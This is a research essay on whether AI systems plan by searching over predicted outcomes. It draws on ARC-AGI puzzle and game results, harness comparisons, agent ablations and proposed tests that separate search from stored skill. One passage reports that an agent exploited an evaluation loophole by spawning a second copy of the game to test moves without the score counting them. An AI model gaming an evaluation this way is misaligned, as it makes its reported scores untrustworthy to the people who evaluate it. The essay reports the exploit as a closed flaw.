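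A model that recognises the format and colours still has to work out each hidden puzzle's own rule. But familiarity can make that much easier by suggesting which rules people tend to invent for these puzzles. The choice of model affects a search so much that it is hard to believe the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that no previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1.

Leaked answers could also inflate scores. ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles, which companies' servers have already processed in earlier tests. Leaked answers are much less likely to explain Chen's 91.25%, which came from fully private puzzles on a computer without internet access. Familiarity with the format could still have helped, because Chen could prepare with the public puzzles.

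Nguyen and Trinh found that extra training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the NVARC network's average from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding 95,993 artificial puzzles based on 12,000 different rules did not improve on the real puzzles alone. The larger collection should have helped if practice with many rules were enough, but the artificial puzzles also looked different. Only about 10% of their outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with about 70% in public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the network may have learned patterns from them that don't suit the real puzzles.

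Familiarity and search therefore both seem to contribute. Familiarity can't explain why the same model solves nearly twice as many puzzles when it gets more time to search, and AlexNot, which uses search alone, solves far fewer than the networks. The Decoder called the fall of the benchmark "another casualty of relentless AI optimization", which is a fair criticism of tools such as Poetiq's that developers tuned for ARC. Their success only weakly supports the strong version of the claim, because the developers had already adapted the search to one kind of goal.

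### Explanations instead of actions

The candidates in an ARC program search are possible explanations of the examples, not actions. When the system runs "mirror left to right" on the first example, it checks the rule against a grid whose answer it already has. A wrong program, like a failed step in a proof, wastes only computing time. Greenblatt's method could therefore succeed by writing thousands of programs and keeping the ones that worked.

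Outside such puzzles, someone who has found the right explanation often still has to decide what to do. After the commander at the plastics factory worked out where the fire was, he had to decide where to send his crew.

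## Games with unstated rules and the need to predict outcomes

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 short video games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, as in the grid puzzles, but they must then use those rules to decide what to do. This makes the games a more direct test of search over consequences.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between turns. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished on their first encounter.

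### Why the score counts actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level:

level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Writing out reasoning and running code don't lower the score, because they don't change anything in the game.

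If a level has five keys and requires a particular sequence of six presses, there are 15,625 possible sequences, and a player who tries them one after another will probably need thousands of attempts. A player who presses each key once, sees what it does and works out the sequence mentally could finish in 11 actions. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, by which point finishing would earn only about 4%.

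Trial and error within these games therefore scores badly. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition still relied on it. The winner, which scored 12.58%, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, kept a map of the situations it had reached.

A low action count is good evidence that the player didn't just try things until something worked. It is weaker evidence that the player predicted outcomes, because someone who already knows a good rule for that kind of game could also finish in few actions.

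### From under 1% to 100%

A score on these games depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can run. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model writes in its replies, but not its private reasoning. A second harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize publishes the scores, and Faisal compares the two harnesses for the latest models:

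| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. These scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The official leaderboard never includes scores from the 25 public games, because those games are easier and developers can study them.

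### What went wrong in the early runs

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the standard harness. The analysts used coding agents to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, then checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how it could help solve the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern shown in the corner.

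The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Chess experts who kept looking at the smothered mate had a similar problem, because a familiar pattern determined what they considered.

A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level's layout happened to make this mistake harmless. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

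ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but did not settle on it. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because its reasoning was hidden in the scored runs, so the analysts used separate runs in which they prompted it to explain itself.

Most of these failures came from a bad world model. Looking further ahead with the wrong rules would not have helped. Similarly, the fire chiefs at the pumping station gained little from comparing options whose effects they couldn't predict.

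### Remembering the plan

The harness was partly to blame for the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the board takes about 4,100 characters, so only about 40 fit, while some levels take people hundreds of actions.

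OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting text. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote roughly a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, but the later results for Astra and Gemini show the same large difference between harnesses. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and the tester reports them along with the cost.

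The weights did not change, so the improvement came from preserving computation the model had already done during the game. A plan several moves long doesn't help a player who forgets it after the first move. The chess transformer that switched between winning plans until the game was drawn had the same weakness.

### Writing the rules as a program

Some developers had their systems write down the rules as a program that can be run. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) describes an agent built on OpenAI's Codex that works roughly like this:

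1. Codex plays a little and writes Python code for what each action does and what wins the level.
2. A checking program replays all the recorded actions in this code and compares the predicted boards with the real ones, cell by cell.
3. Codex simplifies the code by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. A planner, which Codex also writes, looks for a sequence of actions that wins inside the code.
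5. Another program carries out the plan in the real game and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

Anyone can read this agent's world model and watch its search. The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Codex could still act without using the planner, so not every successful move came from such a search. Rodionov suspects that the agent often failed because it settled on a wrong model early and kept refining it.

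In an older version of the setup, one agent apparently avoided the need for a world model. It started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. The copy let it explore moves reversibly, which a planner can normally do only with a model. Rodionov closed the loophole and discarded the results from that version.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that also has a model write the game's mechanism as a program, test it and plan inside it. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a different model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat. Still, 95.35% is far above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with OpenAI's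 two settings. Schema changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much the runnable world model contributed.

### Taking the agent apart

Rodionov tried to find out in July 2026 by testing simpler versions of the agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* compares four variants, each adding a requirement to the one before:

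- The text variant had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The program variant also had to maintain a runnable world model and planning code.
- The simplified variant also received regular prompts to simplify its code.
- The checked variant also received templates and checking programs, and its code had to reproduce every recorded board exactly.

Each variant played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. It carried nothing over from one game to the next. The average scores, in per cent, were:

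| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a runnable world model helped less than Rodionov had expected. It lowered the score in three of the four settings, including both with GPT-5.5. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest. The checked variant always scored highest, but its lead over the text variant ranged from 2 to 13 points, and it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens. A better model or more reasoning effort raised every variant's score, often by more than switching variants did.

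Many of the smaller differences could be chance, because each variant played each game only once per setting. On one game, the checked variant scored 4.76% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and 100% with GPT-5.4 at the same effort. A 95-point swing on one game moves the 25-game average by 3.8 points, more than several of the gaps in the table. The checked variant's lead is more convincing because it appeared in all four settings. It can't be credited to checking alone, though, since that variant also had templates and other helper programs.

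With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and an updated harness, the text variant finished all 183 levels and scored 95.97%. It took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The checked variant scored 98.77% with 7,758 actions, but used more than three times as many tokens. So the strongest model didn't need to maintain a program of the game's rules to play efficiently.

The text variant could still predict outcomes. All four variants could run Python, so it was free to write a short search program, use it once and throw it away. A written description of the rules is also a world model, and a language model can use it to work out the consequences of a move in its reasoning. The experiment compares ways of storing a world model and has no variant without one, so it doesn't show that the text variant had no need to predict.

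GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also released after the public games, so their training data may have included them. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from the board.

### Competition entries with less memory and less code

Entries in the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition had to use open models. The leader in June was The Duck, an entry from the company Tufa Labs in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and ran Python as it played. ARC Prize reports that hand-built tools made the entry perform worse and that letting the model improvise worked better.

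The second- and third-place entries showed a Gemma model pictures of the board and asked it directly for an action. One included software to carry out two steps of search explicitly, generating several candidate actions and scoring them, but that entry's best run had the software switched off. This is only weak evidence against the need for search, because the model may have been comparing options in its own text or activations, or the scoring may have been poor.

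Tufa Labs won the track in December with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The method that won the paper prize gives a model a complete record of its actions and observations and lets it search that record with code. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit that uses this method, says it matched Schema's scores with roughly a fifth of the tokens. Giving a model a good memory and the ability to run code may therefore matter more than instructing it to build a simulator.

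### Astra's notes and plans

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes in more detail how a very successful model plays. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one game, it kept a list of which cells to click for which effects, and wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for moving parts that it named after their colour numbers. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections.

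To write such a plan, Astra had to choose a sequence of actions before taking any of them, so it must have had some idea of where they would lead. The notes don't show whether it considered other plans. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", could be a prediction or a record, depending on whether Astra wrote it before or after turn 5.

Astra's efficiency is stronger evidence. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. A player that needs half as many actions as a typical person can't be relying on trial and error in the game, so it must be choosing good actions before it tries them.

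When Astra could run code, it also wrote its own search programs. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one that modelled the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This is observable search over consequences, in a game whose rules Astra had to discover. But Astra scored about as well on the private games with the provider adapter and none of these programs, so this doesn't prove that the game required search.

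### A high score with reasoning effort set to none

One of Astra's results looks like a counterexample to the middle version. Using the provider adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, compared with 98.6% at maximum effort. If it chose each action in a single forward pass, with no search in its activations, it would have handled new games using stored skill.

But this setting doesn't limit the model to one forward pass per action. Astra still wrote replies, and 100 tokens on each of 300 turns would take 30,000 passes over a game. The adapter kept that text available, so Astra could have worked out the rules and a plan gradually in its notes.

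The costs fit this explanation. The run with no reasoning effort cost $23,457, more than the $18,817 for the run at high effort. Rereading long conversations could account for much of that cost, but lowering the effort setting clearly didn't make the total computation small.

An odd result from the standard harness is consistent with this. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. With no private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have thought privately and then lost the result. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and testing this one would require comparing the replies at the two settings.

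### Whether the games are unfamiliar

ARC Prize took more care than most benchmark makers to make its games novel. Its designers avoided similarities with existing video games, and compared their own games by writing programs to solve them. If two games each need 1,000 lines of code but one 1,000-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar. The private games also use mostly different mechanisms from the public ones, so practising on the public set helps less than it would on an ordinary test.

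Even so, the models had much relevant experience, because mirrors, mazes, guards and pushing appear in many games and in text about them. By September, developers had also had access to the public games for about six months and could have trained models on many imitations, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. If so, Astra was playing a familiar kind of game with new rules. This could explain part of the rise from under 1% to 99.9%, although the change of harness explains another large part.

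Familiarity with the format isn't enough, because a player can learn what a key does in a private game only by pressing it. Soares's argument about biological experiments applies here, since a plan made in advance would have to cover every way the game might work. During the game, Astra had to combine what it had just seen with what it already knew. This supports the part of the middle version that requires new computation while the system solves the problem. It is less certain that this computation was a search, since a model might recognise a mirror puzzle after two moves and remember how such puzzles usually go, much as a fire officer recognises a type of fire.

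The games are also relevant to the strong version. A chess network has one goal built in, while Astra had to infer a different winning condition in each game and then plan for it. Astra's goals were much more varied, but they were all ways to finish a level in a world with fixed rules and no chance events. Prediction is much easier there than in business or politics.

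## Tests that could tell search from stored skill

Since a high score alone doesn't show whether a system searched, an experimenter needs a test in which a system that searches would behave differently from one that doesn't. Five kinds of test could do this, and each can go wrong:

| Test | If the system searches | If it relies on stored skill | What could spoil the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal or rule after training | Its first choice fits the change | It repeats its old choice until experience corrects it | It practised similar changes, or its search uses outdated estimates |
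| Make the problem harder | It needs more computation | It uses about the same amount and makes more mistakes | Long calculations that compare nothing also grow |
| Take away thinking time or memory | It loses most on unfamiliar problems | It loses little on either kind | Unfamiliar problems may simply be harder |
| Edit a predicted outcome | Its choice changes to match | Its choice stays the same | It may recompute the prediction, or the edit may change a stored preference |
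| Change the goal inside the system | It pursues the new goal competently | It carries on as before or breaks down | It may have a stored policy for the new goal |

### Changing a goal or a rule

Outcome devaluation does this with rats, and *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea for artificial agents. An agent first learns a world with two exits, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. The experimenters then cut the better exit to 1 point and confine the agent to a small area around it, where it can discover the change. When they put the agent back in the middle of the world, a good planner should head for the exit worth 2 on its first attempt.

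A simple planner that recalculated the value of every square did that, even when the researchers made it learn slowly. MuZero did not, although it ran a tree search of 50 simulations before each move. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, MuZero at its best settings lost the equivalent of 2,240 training steps to slow adaptation, compared with 7,300 for a model-free learner.

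Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attributed MuZero's poor adaptation partly to its value function. Training after the change had updated that function only near the changed exit, so searches elsewhere still ended in outdated estimates. They found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other systems with learned world models, also adapted poorly. A system that searches can therefore still fail this test.

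A planner may also fail because it learns about changed links more slowly than about changed rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as an alternative explanation for people's choices.

### Making the problem longer

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle whose number of steps they could set exactly. Several equally long chains of points start from one hub. The model receives a list of the links, along with the last point of one chain, and must name that chain's first point after the hub. Nothing near the hub shows which chain is correct, so each extra point adds a step.

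When the models had to answer in a single forward pass, a small transformer solved puzzles of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved puzzles of up to five. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven after seeing some examples. But models trained to write out the chain backward from its end needed only 20 training updates to solve 20-step puzzles.

This fits the idea that long planning has to happen outside a single pass. It's weaker evidence about search, because each point has only one predecessor, so a model working backward never has to choose. A puzzle whose chains branch in both directions would test search better.

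Counting moves instead of measuring computation can also mislead. *CubeBench* (2025), a set of Rubik's Cube tasks, treats many moves as a sign of explicit search and few as a sign of intuition. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, however, few moves were better evidence of planning than many.

### Taking thinking time away

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded chess positions by familiarity without knowing any model's training data. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The unfamiliar ones had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose moves with minimal and with moderate reasoning. A chess engine measured the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, with an illegal move counting as a loss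 of 1,000.

| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | about 51 | 12 | 77% |
| Unfamiliar | about 846 | 299 | 65% |

Taking away thinking time therefore worsened play by about 547 hundredths of a pawn per move in unfamiliar positions and only 40 in familiar ones, as expected under the middle version. In percentage terms, however, the reasoning helped more in familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues prefer the percentages and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers. Neither scale is clearly right, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

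They also acknowledge that the random positions may simply be harder. Their more secure finding is that illegal moves became much more common in unfamiliar positions, although the rules are the same in every position.

### Editing a prediction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the look-ahead they write down, in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The models played the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. The researchers took 9,696 pieces of written reasoning and extracted the moves and replies that each model had considered. Many models wrote out lines several moves deep, but for every model analysed, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the model's choice better than one that used the whole tree of moves and replies.

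The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper look-ahead as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

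So the deeper look-ahead had almost no effect, although a reader would have taken it for planning. The models still searched shallowly, comparing the immediate results of several moves, and models that considered more moves tended to win more games. Deletion is also an imperfect test, because a model can recompute a deleted prediction without writing it down. A more informative test would be to insert a false prediction, such as a winning reply for the opponent, and see whether the model drops the move.

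Edits to activations need similar care. To test for search, an edit should change where an action leads, such as which room is behind a door, without changing how appealing each room is. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers made an agent's internal representation of one patch of its world match that of its goal, and the agent often took a detour there. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent found a way around it. Its choices followed the edits, but it may just have been drawn to anything that resembled the goal.

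### Redirecting a system that doesn't plan

Being easy to redirect looks like good evidence for the strong version, but Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, built an agent that accepts new goals without any planning. It explores without rewards and learns two functions. B turns each place into a list of numbers. F summarises where the agent will tend to go if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy with the label z. To send the agent to a place g, the user sets

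z = B(g)

In each situation s, the agent then takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. To make the agent avoid a place h on the way to g, the user sets z = B(g) − λB(h), where λ controls the size of the penalty. With perfect training, the agent would have the best policy for every possible reward, but in practice z is too short to distinguish all rewards.

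This is related to the successor representation but more flexible, and researchers are still developing it. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) reports a variant that performs 24% better on average on new goals. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent can find z from a sample of rewards by linear regression, without searching through plans.

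Changing z inside such a network can make it head for a new goal by selecting one of many policies it learned in training. A researcher who saw this might mistake it for general search. The agent could even get around a barrier if someone described the barrier to it as a place to avoid. A newly opened shortcut is a harder test, because F still represents the places it connects as far apart, and no choice of z can correct that.

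### One experiment in full

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network searches when it plays a maze game. Doors connect nine rooms, and one room contains a prize. Every game has a new layout, and the network's memory lasts for one game. During training, the prize sometimes moves and doors sometimes close partway through a game, but no new door ever opens.

For the test, the researchers freeze the weights. The network explores a layout and collects the prize several times. They then carry it to a distant room, show it one change, return it to the start and record whether it first turns left or right. They use 200 layouts for each of five conditions:

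1. Nothing changes.
2. The prize moves, which makes the other turn correct.
3. A door on the usual route closes, which also makes the other turn correct.
4. A new door opens and makes the other turn the shorter way.
5. A new door opens, but the usual route is still shorter.

The useless door in condition 5 identifies a network that switches after any surprise. The researchers choose layouts in which heading straight toward the prize is wrong half the time. For comparison, they test a model-free learner, a learner with a successor-style map and a planner. They test the network with and without 20 internal steps of waiting before its turn.

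The table shows **invented results**, as percentages of correct first turns:

| Condition | Model-free learner | Learned map | Planner | Network, no wait | Network, 20-step wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Prize moved | 4 | 95 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Door closed | 4 | 7 | 98 | 61 | 91 |
| Useful new door | 3 | 5 | 98 | 52 | 89 |
| Useless new door | 98 | 97 | 98 | 90 | 95 |

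Random turns would score 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the network's 52% without waiting is no better than guessing. With time to wait, it handles a kind of change that was absent from its training and that the learned map can't handle. This would be good evidence that it computes a new route during the game.

This alone wouldn't show that the network compares predicted outcomes. To test that, the researchers would have to find where the network stores information about the room behind the new door and edit it so that the room is a dead end. If the network searches, it should go back to its usual turn, and random edits of the same size should rarely have this effect. They would also check whether its activations represent both routes before the turn, and whether making one route look worse leads it to choose the other.

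Other results would be harder to interpret. If the network scored 89% without waiting, its search might fit into one forward pass, or it might have updated a stored map on the way back to the start. The researchers could rule out the map update by returning the network to the start with no internal steps in between. If the network failed even with time to wait, they would need to use a probe to check whether its internal state still encoded the new door.

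### Hidden practice, hidden reasoning and lucky heuristics

Unlike the maze network's developers, outsiders testing a commercial language model don't know everything it trained on, so they can't be sure a task is new to it. Placing chess pieces at random reduces this problem, because people almost never play such positions. But a new position may still require only a skill the model already has, perhaps one that came from amortised search. Changing a rule that stayed the same throughout training is therefore a better test.

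Models can also search where testers can't see it. Chen and colleagues could analyse the reasoning of only 14 of their 27 models, because companies release only summaries for the others. As with Astra, setting reasoning effort to "none" may not prevent written planning. Tools cause a similar problem, because a program the model calls may do the searching. This was possible in every variant of Rodionov's ablation.

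A heuristic can look like search if it works in every test case. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B found its way through grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, and the model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. Mazes with a door can't distinguish planning from a habit of fetching keys, because both lead the model to pick up the key.

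Failing to find search inside a network is also weak evidence that the network doesn't search. Suppose a method detects search in half of the networks that do it and never gives a false alarm. If search was 50% likely before the test, it still has a one-in-three chance after the method finds none.

### New ways to measure planning and goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

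goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers separately test how accurately it measures a block when that is its only job. The score is the share of the possible improvement over random building that the model achieves. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 16 cm and full use of its measuring skill would give 17 cm, it scores 0.5. Most of the models tested in 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The score distinguishes a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but doesn't fully use it. However, a model with excellent habits could score 1 without predicting anything.

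Newer tests examine plans more directly. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), models must solve a sliding-tile puzzle in a single reply without outside help. Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every plan, but wasted more moves as the puzzles got longer. A search that stops at the first workable plan would produce this pattern, and so would a fixed method that always works but takes detours, like following the wall of a maze.

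*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) scores only the plan, not the model's explanation of it, and includes tasks that have no solution. These tasks are useful because a model that relies on familiar plans may offer one of them anyway.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how researchers describe the goal. A mouse in a maze might be after one particular piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its path may fit all three. Tests for search over consequences avoid part of this problem, because researchers can test which outcome a system predicts for an action without first deciding what the system's goal is.

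### What would refute each version

The weak version would be false if a system did well on hard, unfamiliar problems without any search in its history. This version rules out almost nothing if all training and all programmers' thinking count as search. It rules out more if search must involve comparing separate candidates, because a network that learned to solve such problems through gradient descent alone, from data that no searcher had produced, would then be a counterexample.

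A single system could refute the middle version if it solved hard problems of a kind that researchers had classed in advance as unfamiliar. It would have to do so with frozen weights and without comparing predicted outcomes in its activations, its writing, a tool or the world. Researchers would also have to identify the method it does use, as one can with the rule for Nim, and show that this method accounts for its success, rather than merely fail to find search.

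Whether the strong version can be refuted depends on what its defenders mean by "any goal". If they mean it literally, the claim is easy to refute. Every real system has some goals it can't represent, so any system that solved hard, unfamiliar problems would be a counterexample. If they mean a broad range of goals, they have to specify the range before the test. Otherwise they can dismiss any contrary result by saying the test problems weren't varied enough.

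Suppose researchers name 20 kinds of problem, and a system solves all of them. They then disable the part that seems to plan for one kind, and the system fails at that kind but still solves the other 19. If the same happens for every kind, the system probably contains 20 narrow searches and no general one. But disabling a part that only passes the goal to a shared search would have the same effect, so the researchers would need to show that each part does its own searching.
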